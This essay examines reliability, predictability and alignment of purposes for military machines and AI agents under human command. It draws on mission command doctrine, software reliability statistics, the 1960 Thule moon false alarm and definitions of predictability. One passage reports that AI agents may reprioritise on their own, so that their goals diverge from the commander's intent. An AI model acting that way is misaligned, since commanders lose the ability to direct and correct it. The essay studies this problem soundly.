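# Reliability, Predictability and Alignment of Purposes in Machines under Human Command

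## What a person in command needs from a machine

Reliability, predictability and alignment of purposes matter to anyone who gives a machine a task and answers for the result. A reliable machine does its job without failing. A predictable machine does what people expected it to do. A machine's purpose is aligned with a person's when its behaviour is directed at the result the person wants. In everyday speech, "reliable" can mean any of the three, whether people are describing a car, a colleague or a guard dog.

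Military forces have some of the oldest and most explicit rules for delegating tasks, and they are now buying machines to fit into those rules. In June 2026 the US Department of War launched Agent Network, in which AI agents (programs that pursue a goal over many steps and choose their own actions) are to search intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) open *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* with that launch and ask how much confidence in such agents the available tests can justify.

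### Command, control and the operator

Command and control is the military term for the arrangements by which those in authority direct, monitor and correct forces or machines. The U.S. Army's manual on the subject, *ADP 6-0, Mission Command* (2019), defines it in terms of a person, a properly designated commander who exercises authority and direction over forces to accomplish a mission.

Richard and colleagues define command as setting the intent and the starting conditions, and control as changing conditions as the situation develops. For example, a general commands by deciding that a bridge must stay open until Thursday, and an officer controls by moving a platoon because the river has risen. Because the definitions don't specify who or what does either job, an analyst can describe how a machine has taken over part of the work before anyone has settled whether doctrine permits it.

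The operator is the person who gives the machine its task, supervises it and can intervene. The operator may report to a commander, who may know the machine only through those reports.

*Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), 2019) distinguishes three modes of control, which differ in how much the operator does by hand. Under direct control, a person constantly operates every function, either on site or remotely. Under shared control, the person operates some functions and supervises the machine as it performs the others. Under supervisory control, the machine performs the task by itself, and the person watches, gives instructions and takes over when necessary.

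A driver can use all of these kinds of control on one trip. In town she steers, accelerates and brakes. On an open road she may switch on cruise control, which holds the speed while she steers. If the car can also keep its lane and its distance, she only has to watch the road with her hands near the wheel. The ICRC's example of shared control in weapons is the armed drone, which may fly and navigate by itself while a person at a remote station controls the targeting. Most existing weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention work under supervisory control, on narrow tasks and in surroundings simple enough to be fairly predictable.

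Civilian engineers often have to use supervisory control because signals take too long to reach machines such as spacecraft and seabed robots for anyone to steer them by hand. To judge when and how to step in, a supervisor must predict what the machine will do, which also requires knowing what its surroundings will be like. The ICRC calls this predictive control and considers it difficult in most real settings, because they keep changing. Even a supervisor who sees trouble coming may not have enough time or a working means to stop it.

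Engineers took the term "supervisory control" from the management of people. A supervisor gives staff general directions, and the staff turn these into detailed actions and report a summary back to her. The more capable the staff, the less she has to deal with the details. Anyone who thinks of a machine this way is borrowing a model of delegation from human organisations, and armies have developed that model more fully than most.

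### How commanders delegate to people

Orders go out of date quickly in war. After Napoleon defeated the Prussian army at Jena, reformers realized that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did, and would respond better if they could act on what they knew. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, wanted orders to give the main objective and the specific missions and leave tactical details to subordinates. The German army wrote this approach, *Auftragstaktik* or "mission tactics", into its regulations in 1888. Its descendant, mission command, is the U.S. Army's current approach to command and control.

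Mission command depends on mission orders, which state the result a subordinate must achieve and leave the method to her. The most important part of a mission order is the commander's intent, a statement of the operation's purpose and the conditions the commander wants at its end. The U.S. Army wants commanders to prepare this statement personally, keep it to a brief paragraph, and make it clear enough for soldiers two levels down to remember.

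The commander's intent matters most when the plan fails. Subordinates follow their orders until they realise that the orders no longer suit the situation. They must then pursue the intent by other means and report the change when they can. The U.S. Army calls this disciplined initiative and sets limits on it. A subordinate who has time should first tell the commander what has changed and what she proposes to do. She should consider whether the gain outweighs the risk of disrupting the coordination of the larger operation, and whether the action furthers the higher commander's intent. If she still cannot decide whether to ask or to seize a fleeting opportunity, she should act, provided she can stay within the intent.

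Two of the manual's historical cases show what this requires of people. In April 1864 Ulysses S. Grant wrote to William T. Sherman that he wanted him to break up Joseph Johnston's Confederate army and get as far as he could into the enemy's country, damaging its war resources. Grant said he would not lay down a plan of campaign, but he asked to see Sherman's. Within the week Sherman sent his plan and restated its purpose in his own words, which was to keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant or against Nathaniel Banks, another Union general. This let Grant check, before anybody marched, whether Sherman had understood him.

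On the night of 9–10 July 1943, 3,400 American paratroopers jumped over Sicily to form a buffer ahead of the landing from the sea, but winds of up to 40 knots blew them far from their drop zones. Small groups attacked whatever German or Italian positions they found nearby, cut communications lines and set up roadblocks. The most exaggerated German reports put their number at ten times the true figure. The example comes from a manual that recommends initiative and was probably chosen because initiative paid off, so it gives little evidence of how often that happens. It does show how initiative can work when soldiers can no longer follow a plan but still know its purpose.

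Commanders delegate more in some situations than in others. They tightly control the flight and landing of an air assault because many units must coordinate closely, but they can give subordinates more freedom in a pursuit. The U.S. Army also wants commanders to consider how well trained their subordinates are, how much commanders and subordinates trust and understand each other, and how much legal or ethical ambiguity the task involves.

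A commander can delegate authority, and her subordinates answer to her for how they use it, but she remains responsible for what they do. She therefore has good reason to find out what sort of subordinate she has, and even more reason when the subordinate is a machine that nobody can hold to account.

### Carrying the model over to machines

Defence ministries already describe machines in the language of mission command. *Trusted autonomous systems in defence* (Krause, 2021) quotes the UK Ministry of Defence's definition of an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding high-level intent and direction" and of choosing among courses of action to bring about a desired state. Krause treats autonomy as a matter of degree that varies with the relationship between operator and machine, the kinds of decision people hand over, and the machine's maturity and reliability.

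Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, take the model much further. Much of the debate on autonomous weapons has concerned "meaningful human control", which they take to mean direct oversight of a system's actions and the ability to intervene in them. They would replace it with meaningful human command, under which the machine acts by itself within the commander's intent, as a subordinate officer would. Their reasons are largely practical. An enemy can disrupt the communication link that continuous control depends on, and direct control sacrifices the speed that the force wanted the machine for.

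Yet the assessment that Hepworth and colleagues build on gives only qualified support where the model most needs it. They reproduce Bunker's 2020 judgement of which principles of mission command apply to machines. Competence and the acceptance of risk apply, but mutual trust does not, because a commander may gain confidence in a machine, but the machine has no shared experience or common belief from which it could trust her in return. Shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative, the principles the paratroopers relied on in Sicily, all receive a "yes and no". Hepworth and colleagues grant that a machine is more likely to misinterpret its task and act outside the commander's bounds in a more complex environment. They place some hope in careful interface design and in formal languages that translate military phrasing into a form a computer can process.

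Bunker wrote before AI agents could take orders in ordinary language, and that ability might turn some of the "yes and no" into "yes". An agent can restate an order as fluently as Sherman did. But Grant knew Sherman as well as having his letter, and an agent's restatement may be much weaker evidence of what it will do later. According to Richard and colleagues, agents characteristically adjust their priorities to the circumstances without explicit instruction, and the resulting goals may diverge from the ones they received. Mission command is meant to encourage the same flexibility in a lieutenant who shares the commander's purpose.

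The ICRC disagrees with Hepworth and colleagues. It holds that the most effective answer to the unpredictability of autonomous targeting is for people to keep direct control of the targeting functions, even if the machine handles the rest. The dispute is partly legal and ethical, but it is also partly about how particular machines behave when nobody is correcting them, which can be studied empirically.

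### The operator's three questions

In a hypothetical case, a commander responsible for an airfield near a front line orders a lieutenant to protect it with an automated air-defence battery. The battery consists of a radar, a computer and a set of missile launchers. In automatic mode, it fires at any approaching object whose speed is within a certain range and whose path ends inside the airfield's perimeter. The lieutenant, who operates the battery from a screen, can hold its fire or switch off automatic mode.

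Real systems use similar rules. According to the ICRC, many air-defence systems fire when their sensors detect an incoming object within set limits of speed and trajectory. This does not require AI, and existing weapons with autonomous targeting mostly run on simple, fixed rules. The ICRC also cites a 2017 survey in which Boulanin and Verbruggen of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute found 154 weapon systems with autonomy in some aspect of targeting, 49 of which could select and attack targets without human intervention. In 2019 a person supervised almost all such weapons in real time, and their users mostly switched on the autonomous modes for limited periods.

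The commander wants more than she put in her order. She wants aircraft to keep taking off and landing, and she wants the battery to spare her own returning pilots and any airliner that has strayed from its route. Her purpose is this whole result, including what must not happen along the way. The rule about speeds and paths is the specification, the stated function that engineers built the battery to perform and tested it against. A human gunner ordered to "protect the airfield" would use training and common sense to fill in much of what the order leaves out, but the battery has only the rule.

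Before he switches the battery to automatic mode, the lieutenant wants to know how reliable it is. Reliability is the probability that a machine performs its specified function under stated conditions for a stated time or number of uses. For the battery, this is the probability that the radar detects an incoming missile and the launcher fires, given that the missile's speed and path are covered by the rule. Engineers can estimate this from tests and service records, but the estimate applies only to the function and conditions they specified.

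The lieutenant also wants to know whether he can predict what the battery will do. Predictability is how well a given person or model can forecast what a machine will do, or what will result, in a particular case. The ICRC distinguishes knowing how a system works from knowing what will happen when it is used. The lieutenant may know the firing rule by heart and still not know whether the battery will fire tonight, at what, or where the wreckage will land. The engineer who wrote the rule may foresee more than he does, and the commander may foresee less.

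His last question is whether the battery is trying to do what he and his commander want. This is a question about alignment of purposes, meaning agreement between what the machine's behaviour pursues and what the person in authority wants. "Trying" is a figure of speech here, since a battery with a fixed rule wants nothing, but its behaviour tends towards a result, the destruction of whatever meets the rule, and the lieutenant can compare that result with the commander's purpose. Suppose one of the airfield's own jets comes home damaged, flying fast and low, straight at the runway. Even if the battery fires exactly as specified and the lieutenant knew it would, the commander has lost a pilot she wanted to protect.

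A yes to one of the commander's questions does not answer the others. The battery is reliable if its behaviour matches its specification, predictable if it matches somebody's forecast, and aligned if it matches what the commander wants.

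## What reliability measures and what it leaves out

If a supplier tells the lieutenant that his air-defence battery is 99% reliable, the lieutenant still knows very little about it. The figure depends on the function the supplier had in mind, the conditions, and the length of time or number of uses. If the supplier chose these differently, the same battery could score 70%.

### Function, conditions and time

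The specified function determines what counts as a failure. Suppose the battery must launch a missile within eight seconds of detecting an object that meets its firing rule. Unless the specification also covers hitting, a launch within eight seconds is a success and a later one is a failure, whether or not the missile hits. Two suppliers could quote very different reliability figures for identical batteries if one counts launches and the other counts hits.

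The conditions include anything around the machine that affects whether it works, such as dust, jamming, the power supply and the number of aircraft overhead. They matter for software as well as launchers. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that engineers speak loosely of a program's reliability when they mean its reliability in a particular environment. An operating system may be far more reliable at one site than at another.

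The right measure depends on the machine's job. For a system that continuously controls something dangerous, Littlewood and Strigini suggest a rate of failures over time. A reactor's emergency shut-down system acts only in an emergency, so its engineers need the probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails when it is needed. For a telephone exchange, availability, the share of time it is in service, may matter most. The airfield's battery resembles the shut-down system. In most hours it has nothing to shoot at, so a failure rate per hour would make it look more reliable than it is.

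### The constant failure rate

For a machine that runs continuously, the simplest model assumes a constant failure rate, written λ (lambda). While the machine is working, it is equally likely to fail in the next minute however long it has already run. The probability that it is still working after a time t is then

R(t) = exp(−λt)

where exp is the exponential function. If λ is one failure per 1,000 hours, the machine has a 99% chance of getting through 10 hours and about a 90% chance of getting through 100. Its mean time to failure is 1/λ, or 1,000 hours, but its chance of lasting that long is only 37%.

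The model suits many physical parts in the middle of their lives, after the badly made ones have broken and before the rest wear out. Software, however, does not wear out or break, as two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, observed in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Its faults are present from the start. They wrote that software reliability is in one sense "meaningless", because a program either meets its specification or does not.

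The randomness in a program's failures comes from its inputs, which its surroundings supply. Suppose each input has the same small probability p of triggering a fault. The probability that the program handles n inputs without failing is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If K inputs arrive every hour, then n = Kt in t hours, and for small p this probability is very close to exp(−Kpt). This is the exponential formula again, with λ = Kp.

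The derivation also shows that the formula fits software badly when p changes from one input to the next. A program that accumulates a small timing error every hour is more likely to fail in its hundredth hour than in its first. Similar inputs often come in runs, so a radar that misreads one aircraft in a formation will probably misread the others, and its failures will cluster. A software update can suddenly raise or lower p. An enemy who discovers an input that makes the battery fail will send more of the same, so λ will then depend on what the enemy knows. Butler and Finelli assume a constant p to be generous, because if p varied during a mission, testers would have to estimate it separately for each stage, which would take even more testing.

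### What a clean test record can establish

Suppose testers run the battery through n trials and it never fails. It could still fail later, but they can set an upper limit on its failure probability, p. The probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 0.05 when p is about 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. If p were higher, this result would occur less than 5% of the time, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/n.

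Three hundred trials without a failure support the claim that a battery's failure rate is below 1%, but no stronger claim. The battery may be perfect, but the testers cannot rule out a failure rate of one in 150. To claim a rate below 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000 trials without a failure. No armed force will fire 30,000 missiles to test a battery, so most of those trials would have to use simulated targets or recorded radar data, and the failure rate they measure may differ from the rate in actual use.

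Littlewood and Strigini ask what a program's failure-free record implies about its future. In their Bayesian approach, an observer starts with some belief about the failure rate and revises it as evidence comes in. If the observer starts with essentially no opinion, a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing has a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of running for another t hours without failing. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has only a 50% chance of running for the next 1,000 without one.

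An observer with good prior reasons for confidence in a system can claim more than testing alone would support, but most of the confidence then comes from those reasons. In one example, the goal is to show that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, but the testers can test for only a thousand. To reach that conclusion, they essentially have to believe it before they start testing.

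### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

The best-known reliability requirement in civil aviation is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini report a calculation that a system that just met this requirement would still have about a one in ten chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft carries many critical systems.

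By their formula, an observer without prior beliefs must see a system run for a billion hours (about 114,000 years) without failure to have even odds that it will run for another billion. Butler and Finelli use a stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. One copy of a system that met this target would run for an average of 1,141,550 years before its first failure. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

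Engineers have tried several ways around this, and neither pair of researchers thinks any of them works. One is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures from testing a command and control system, the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testers find and fix the faults that cause frequent failures first, and must wait longer and longer for the rest. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error roughly once in 5,000 years of running. Any repair may also introduce a new fault, and the only direct way to find out is to run the program for a long time again.

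Another approach is to have several teams write the same program separately and use the majority result. Suppose that three versions each fail once in a million runs and the program runs once a second. Butler and Finelli calculate that if the versions fail independently, the probability of two or more failing together is about one in a hundred million per hour. Without independence, it could be anything from zero to about 1%. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found that they failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Part of the explanation is that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one version fail is more likely to make another fail too.

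A developer's good record also gives less assurance about its next system than one might hope. If all n systems built with a developer's method have succeeded, and we started with no opinion of the method, the estimated probability that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 11/12, which is a decent reason to hire the developer but leaves a one-in-twelve chance that its next system fails.

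Measuring software reliability can still be useful. Ashmore (2014), of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify it in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. He warns that, where they can, those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Butler and Finelli also identify an exception to their own argument. If a system receives one input a month and testers can try one every tenth of a second, a test that would have taken a million years takes about sixteen days. However, somebody must also decide whether each output was right, which often takes longer than producing it.

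Regulators have mostly responded by setting less demanding reliability requirements for software. According to Littlewood and Strigini, guidance for the British nuclear industry told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, a level that 30,000 failure-free trials can support. Plant designers have to provide the remaining safety through separate protective systems. Aviation authorities kept their very low target failure rate for the aircraft but declined to set a numerical target for its software, relying instead on guidelines for good practice. People still cannot demonstrate all they want to know about complex machines. In *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), Farrell, Luckcuck and other participants in a workshop on the subject call the assurance of autonomous systems "unresolved".

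How much this matters to the commander depends on which failure worries her. Littlewood and Strigini note that military systems often have lower safety requirements than comparable civil ones, because armed forces accept some risk from their own equipment in exchange for protection from the enemy. She might accept a battery that lets one missile in fifty through, and a few hundred trials could show that it does better. She would want a much lower probability of shooting down a stray airliner, and showing that the battery achieves it would take many more trials with airliners in them.

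### Easy cases and hard cases

All of these calculations assume that the trials resemble the battery's real work. If they don't, even a very long test can give the wrong answer.

Suppose that an air-defense battery fails in 0.1% of easy cases, such as a single missile in a clear sky, and in 20% of hard ones, such as several missiles flying low through jamming. If 1% of the cases in the test set are hard, the overall failure rate is 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 20%, or about 0.3%. If the army then sends the battery to a front where 30% of the cases are hard, the failure rate there is 0.70 × 0.1% + 0.30 × 20%, or about 6%. The battery is unchanged and the test figure was calculated correctly, but the battery fails about twenty times as often at the front because more of the cases there are hard.

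The army would have had no warning from a clean test record. With a failure rate of 0.3%, the battery has about a 40% chance of passing 300 test cases without a failure. The testers could then claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, and the claim would be true of the test set. But only about three of the 300 cases were hard. To make the same claim about hard cases, they would need 300 hard cases without a failure.

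Reporting the two rates separately would let anyone who knew the mix of cases at the front work out the rate there. This works only if the testers divided the cases correctly. If the hard cases at the front are hard for some other reason, such as a new kind of decoy, the 20% may not apply to them. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that nobody could use results from one environment to predict a program's reliability in another, because nobody knew how to measure what makes an environment stressful for software. A bridge that holds forty tonnes will also hold thirty, but software that passes a demanding test may still fail on a particular combination of ordinary inputs.

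In war, an opponent also tries to change the mix. Hall, an analyst on the US Joint Staff, observes in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* (2017) that operators find it increasingly difficult to predict how a system will perform against an adversary who adapts. An enemy who learns that low, jammed approaches work will use more of them, so their share may go from 30% to 60% within a week, which would bring the failure rate to about 12%.

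### Doing the wrong thing as specified

Even a perfect test on representative cases measures only how often the machine departs from its specification. Testers therefore record a success when the battery shoots down the airfield's own damaged jet, as its firing rule requires.

A real air-defence system nearly produced a much worse result of this kind. In November 1957, weeks after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the US Air Force set goals for a Ballistic Missile Early Warning System. According to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, a declassified Air Force history, these included "100 per cent reliability" and the rejection of false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena. Each station's search and tracking radars were together supposed to give it a 99% capability of detecting a raid. That figure doesn't measure how often a station would report an attack that wasn't happening.

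The station at Thule in Greenland began initial operation on 1 October 1960. To save money, the Air Force had postponed the station's tracking radar, which was partly meant to reduce false alarms. On 5 October, radar echoes from the rising moon registered as a large Soviet missile attack.

*The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) opens with this episode. Brian Cantwell Smith, a computer scientist and philosopher, says the system's designers had not predicted the echo. The officers who assessed the threat decided the attack was implausible, partly because the system was new and partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. Accounts differ on how alarming the signal was. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) says it indicated an attack with 99.9% certainty, a figure that deserves some caution. A Fandom wiki article, a weaker source, says the computer never predicted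 an impact.

The moon is neither a meteor nor an atmospheric phenomenon, so a tester who checked the station against that part of the requirement, clause by clause, would have had no reason to wait for moonrise. The tester could have passed a system that mistook the moon for a nuclear attack.

Smith says that even a program mathematically proven to meet its specification could have raised the alarm. By 1985 the US Defense Department had spent millions of dollars on program verification, which attempts such proofs. Every program works with a model of the world, which keeps some details and drops the rest. A proof can establish that the program fits the model, but not that the model fits the world. Smith also gives the example of traffic lights that detect waiting vehicles by their metal. Cyclists can wait a long time at these lights because a bicycle contains too little metal to be detected.

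He also doubts that proving a program does "what was intended" could fix this, because different people intend different things. The public wants peace. The president thinks peace requires a strong defence, and the defence department thinks a strong defence requires nuclear weapons. The weapons designers ask for a system that monitors radar signals. Finally, a technician has to write a program that distinguishes a two-volt signal from a four-volt one. That program may be flawless, but the people at the top wanted never to start a war by accident, and the reliability figure measures the machine only against the technician's task.

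Smith accepts that verification has its place, so his conclusion about it is less "drastic" than Ladkin, a critic of his essay, says. A proof can rule out mistakes in how a program implements its specification, and those mistakes can also kill people. Littlewood and Strigini, who do not object to mathematics, also recognise that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its environment, whereas the product itself has to work in the real environment. Engineers who build physical things allow for this difference by making them stronger than the calculations require, but software engineers have no obvious equivalent.

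One could try to close the gap by redefining reliability. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) calls software reliable to the extent that it consistently meets its requirements. It explains this as making good decisions in all situations, including those where the software should break a rule, as when a car briefly drives on the wrong side of the road to avoid a crash. This is closer to what most people want from a machine. But the paper leaves open what a good decision is, and until that is settled, testers can't count failures as they can under the narrow definition.

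Engineers distinguish verification, which in Hall's terms concerns whether a system meets its requirements, from validation, which concerns whether it operates as intended. A reliability figure based on the written specification is a result of verification, not validation.

Nancy Leveson, one of the two researchers who tested the 27 programs, argues that reliability and safety are different properties and that neither guarantees the other. At the airfield, the battery that follows its rule and shoots down the damaged jet is reliable but unsafe. If its launcher had jammed, the battery would have been unreliable, but the pilot would have lived. Fixing the launcher would make the battery more reliable and more dangerous to that pilot.

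The two properties are still connected, especially in machines whose job is to protect people. A battery that never fires endangers no friendly aircraft but leaves the airfield open to attack. It therefore matters which failures the engineers reduce. Littlewood and Strigini, citing Leveson's work, recommend looking specifically for dangerous kinds of failure instead of every departure from the specification. They point out that the risk with an alarm system depends on how often it misses a danger, how often it raises a false alarm, and how the people who hear it are trained. A single failure rate that combines misses and false alarms doesn't show how often each occurs, which is what the commander most needs to know.

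### One figure for the buyer

Nathan Wood, who writes on the ethics of autonomous weapons, argues in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* that people should ask whether a weapon is reliable for a given task and user, not whether it is reliable in general. He rejects the common criticism that autonomous weapons cannot reliably tell soldiers from civilians, because he thinks no such general verdict is possible.

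"Reliability, Predictability and Alignment of Purposes in Machines under Human Command" begins with a rifle and measures its reliability only by how often it jams. The rifle will jam least in a laboratory, more in a forest, and most in a sandy desert. A trained marine in the desert clears sand from the breach and keeps more from getting in, so the rifle jams less often for him than it would for a novice in the same place.

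The example of easy and hard cases can also include the marine. A good battery crew recognises conditions that the machine handles badly and switches off automatic mode, so hard cases make up a smaller share of those the machine faces alone. If that share falls from 30% to 10%, the machine's failure rate falls from about 6% to about 2%. The crew must then handle the cases it takes over by hand, so the army should measure the combined failure rate of crew and machine.

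Wood is less convincing about blame. He discusses anti-radiation missiles, which home in on the strongest radio source in their field of view and generally cannot distinguish a military transmitter from a civilian one. In an area that contains both, they may well hit the civilian one. Wood still regards the missiles as reliable and blames the users for firing them there. This may be fair when the users knew the limits and had a choice. But a manufacturer could call almost any weapon reliable by excluding the situations in which it fails from its intended use. A buyer told that a missile is reliable within its intended use should therefore ask how much of the expected fighting is likely to meet those conditions.

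Buyers have good reasons to want a single reliability figure. They have to compare bids, write an enforceable contract, and decide whether a weapon goes forward. Hall writes that in US practice, an initial safety assurance should be complete before a weapon enters engineering and manufacturing development, and that performance parameters from that stage are used in later testing. At that point nobody can know which crew will use the weapon, or where.

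A single reliability figure can show that an artefact falls below a minimum standard. A rifle that jams on every tenth shot in the laboratory is a bad rifle, and Wood grants that virtually every artefact has some basic level of reliability that testing can determine. If one battery fails less often than its competitor in every kind of case, the buyer can rank them without knowing where they will be used. But if each fails less often in some kinds of case, the ranking depends on the use. Suppose the battery from the earlier example is Battery A, and a competitor, Battery B, fails in 1% of easy cases and 5% of hard ones.

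| Share of hard cases | Battery A fails in | Battery B fails in |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (the test set) | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| 30% (the front) | 6.1% | 2.2% |

A buyer who relies on the test set chooses A, although B would have served the soldiers at the front better. The ranking reverses when about 6% of the cases are hard, so even a rough estimate of the share of hard cases would help the buyer more than extra precision in the test result.

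The buyer can therefore partly address Wood's concern with a contract that sets a separate maximum failure rate for each set of conditions and requires tests by ordinary crews instead of the manufacturer's own. This costs more, because every rate needs its own trials. Twenty combinations of weather, jamming and crew experience, each with a limit of 1%, would take at least 6,000 trials without a failure. The buyer will have to decide which combinations matter most, based on how she expects the weapon to be used.

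## What predictability measures, and for whom

Separate failure rates for each set of conditions would help a buyer choose between two batteries. The lieutenant at the airfield must decide only whether to leave automatic mode on tonight, with low cloud over the runway and two of the airfield's own jets still out. He needs a forecast for this particular case, and a failure rate is just a starting point for making it.

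### One machine, several forecasters

How accurately someone can predict a machine's behavior depends on the machine, its surroundings, and what that person knows. Suppose a fast aircraft approaches the airfield at night. The engineer who wrote the firing rule remembers every threshold in it, so with the radar data she could predict whether the battery will fire. But she is in another country and doesn't know who is flying tonight. The lieutenant knows who is flying, but he may not remember the rule's upper speed limit. A farmer next to the airfield knows neither the rule nor who is flying, and can predict only that there will be noise on some nights.

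In *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a summary of research at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021) conclude that predictability varies with people's capacity to understand the system and with the system's environment, among other things, and is neither static nor universally measurable. A claim that a weapon is predictable is therefore incomplete unless it specifies to whom and in what environment.

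The commander also wants the battery to be hard for the enemy to predict, because an enemy who knows the speed range will fly just outside it. She wants the lieutenant to predict it well, and she may want the farmer to know enough to keep out of the field where debris falls.

### Process and outcome

The ICRC, drawing on a 2018 meeting with independent experts in robotics and AI, distinguishes two senses of predictability. In the narrow sense, a weapon is predictable if its user knows the process by which it carries out a task. In the broad sense, it is predictable if the user knows what will result from activating it in a particular circumstance. These can be called process predictability and outcome predictability.

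Few weapons work more simply than an anti-personnel landmine, which detonates when something over a certain weight presses on it. If it does so every time, it is reliable, and a soldier can learn how it works in one sentence. But the soldier who buries it does not know who or what will step on it, or when. It could be an enemy scout tomorrow or a child in ten years. The ICRC says this unpredictability led to indiscriminate effects in most places where anti-personnel mines were used, and so to the 1997 convention that prohibits them.

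The ICRC's other example is a loitering weapon, a cross between a missile and a drone, set to attack radars. It searches until it detects a particular type of radar signal, then flies towards the source and explodes. Again, it may do this without fail, and its user may know exactly what sets it off. But the user still does not know which radar it will find, where or when it will attack, or whether civilians will be nearby.

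An autonomous weapon's surroundings trigger its attack, as with a mine. A soldier with a rifle chooses the target, time and place of an attack, but whoever sets off a mine determines all three. The ICRC concludes that the outcome of using any autonomous weapon is somewhat unpredictable, however simple its software, although limits on the weapon's task, area and operating time can reduce this unpredictability.

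Predictability also depends on how detailed a forecast the user needs. An army that lays 10,000 mines across a valley can be fairly sure that some will kill people, but not who the victims will be. Spazian and colleagues describe a similar paradox about responsibility. Nobody may have been able to anticipate a particular technical failure, but the common knowledge that autonomous systems fail may itself be a reason to anticipate harm. A commander who must judge whether one attack is lawful needs to know more than that some harm will happen somewhere.

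The ICRC treats process predictability as a component of outcome predictability, and Article 36, an organisation that works on weapons policy, argues in a podcast that people who do not sufficiently understand a system lose predictability. But the ICRC also gives an example in which an observer can predict the outcome without being able to predict the process. It compares reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward, to a drop of water landing on an unfamiliar mountain. An observer can predict that the drop will reach the lake below, but not its route, when it will arrive, or what will happen on the way.

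The observer can predict the outcome well but almost nothing about the process that leads to it. That may be enough for a drop of water, but when an armed robot is on its way to a bridge, its route matters a great deal because it may pass through a village.

Machine learning generally weakens process predictability, because the program builds its own model from data and even its developer doesn't know what it has learned. A program that keeps learning after deployment may also change after its operator has got used to it. When many robots interact in a swarm, their joint behaviour may surprise people who can predict each robot separately.

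### Where the definitions differ

Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for UNIDIR, pairs predictability with understandability. AI should do what people expect, for reasons they can understand. A lieutenant who has watched the battery for a hundred nights may be sure, without knowing why, that it never fires at helicopters. He can predict the battery but doesn't understand it, so he will have no warning that his prediction may fail when a new, faster helicopter arrives. He would understand how a landmine works but be unable to predict when it will go off.

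The ethicist Wendell Wallach, in *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2016), defines predictability in a weapon as the anticipated behaviour occurring within the task limits of the design, "yielding the intended result", so his definition requires success. He was addressing states considering limits on autonomous weapons, and he thought they needed the term because engineers' traditional standards of reliability were no longer enough.

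*Artificial Intelligence for National Security* (Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues, 2022) defines predictability as the degree to which somebody can answer the question "what will an AI system do?", whether or not the system succeeds. Its "predictability problem" covers both correct and incorrect outcomes, including those that are formally correct but unwanted, and concerns whether people could have foreseen the outcome when they deployed the system.

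Suppose the lieutenant sees the damaged jet from the airfield coming in fast and low, remembers the firing rule, and correctly predicts that the battery will shoot it down. The outcome is predictable in this circumstance in the ICRC's broad sense, but the battery is not predictable by Wallach's definition, because nobody intended the result. Under the definition that Taddeo and colleagues use, the answer depends on when the lieutenant could have known. If he switched on automatic mode at dusk and the jet was hit at midnight, he may have foreseen the shot only when it was too late to matter.

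Wallach's definition suits a government deciding which weapons to allow, since the government wants weapons that do what their users intend. But the definition leaves no way to call a weapon predictably harmful, which is what the lieutenant needs to tell his commander. He could say this under a definition that separates what people expect the weapon to do from what they want it to do.

Wallach also says that only laws of physics are absolutely predictable and that everything else has degrees of predictability, which one can in theory express as probabilities. In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues likewise treat predictability as a spectrum. They point out that this makes it hard to apply the ICRC's 2021 recommendation to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons, because somebody has to decide where on the spectrum the ban begins.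 They add that a very unpredictable weapon might be acceptable if it could do only negligible harm. Wallach similarly notes that the same chance of a surprise is a much greater risk with a ballistic missile than with a machine gun.

### Deterministic programs can still surprise people

A program is deterministic if the same inputs and starting state always produce the same output. Behaviour is repeatable if people who recreate the conditions see it again. Engineers value both properties because they make faults easier to find, but a machine may have both and still be unpredictable to its operator.

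A sentry robot might patrol an airfield by choosing its turns with a pseudo-random number generator, a formula that produces a long, random-looking sequence from a starting number called a seed. The robot is deterministic, so the same seed always produces the same patrol. An engineer who has the seed could print the whole night's route in advance, but a lieutenant who doesn't have it can only guess which way the robot will turn at each corner.

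If the engineer replaces the formula with a chip that measures electrical noise, the patrol is no longer deterministic or repeatable, but the lieutenant's forecasts are as good as before. He still can't say which way the robot will turn, and he can still expect it to pass each gate about six times a night.

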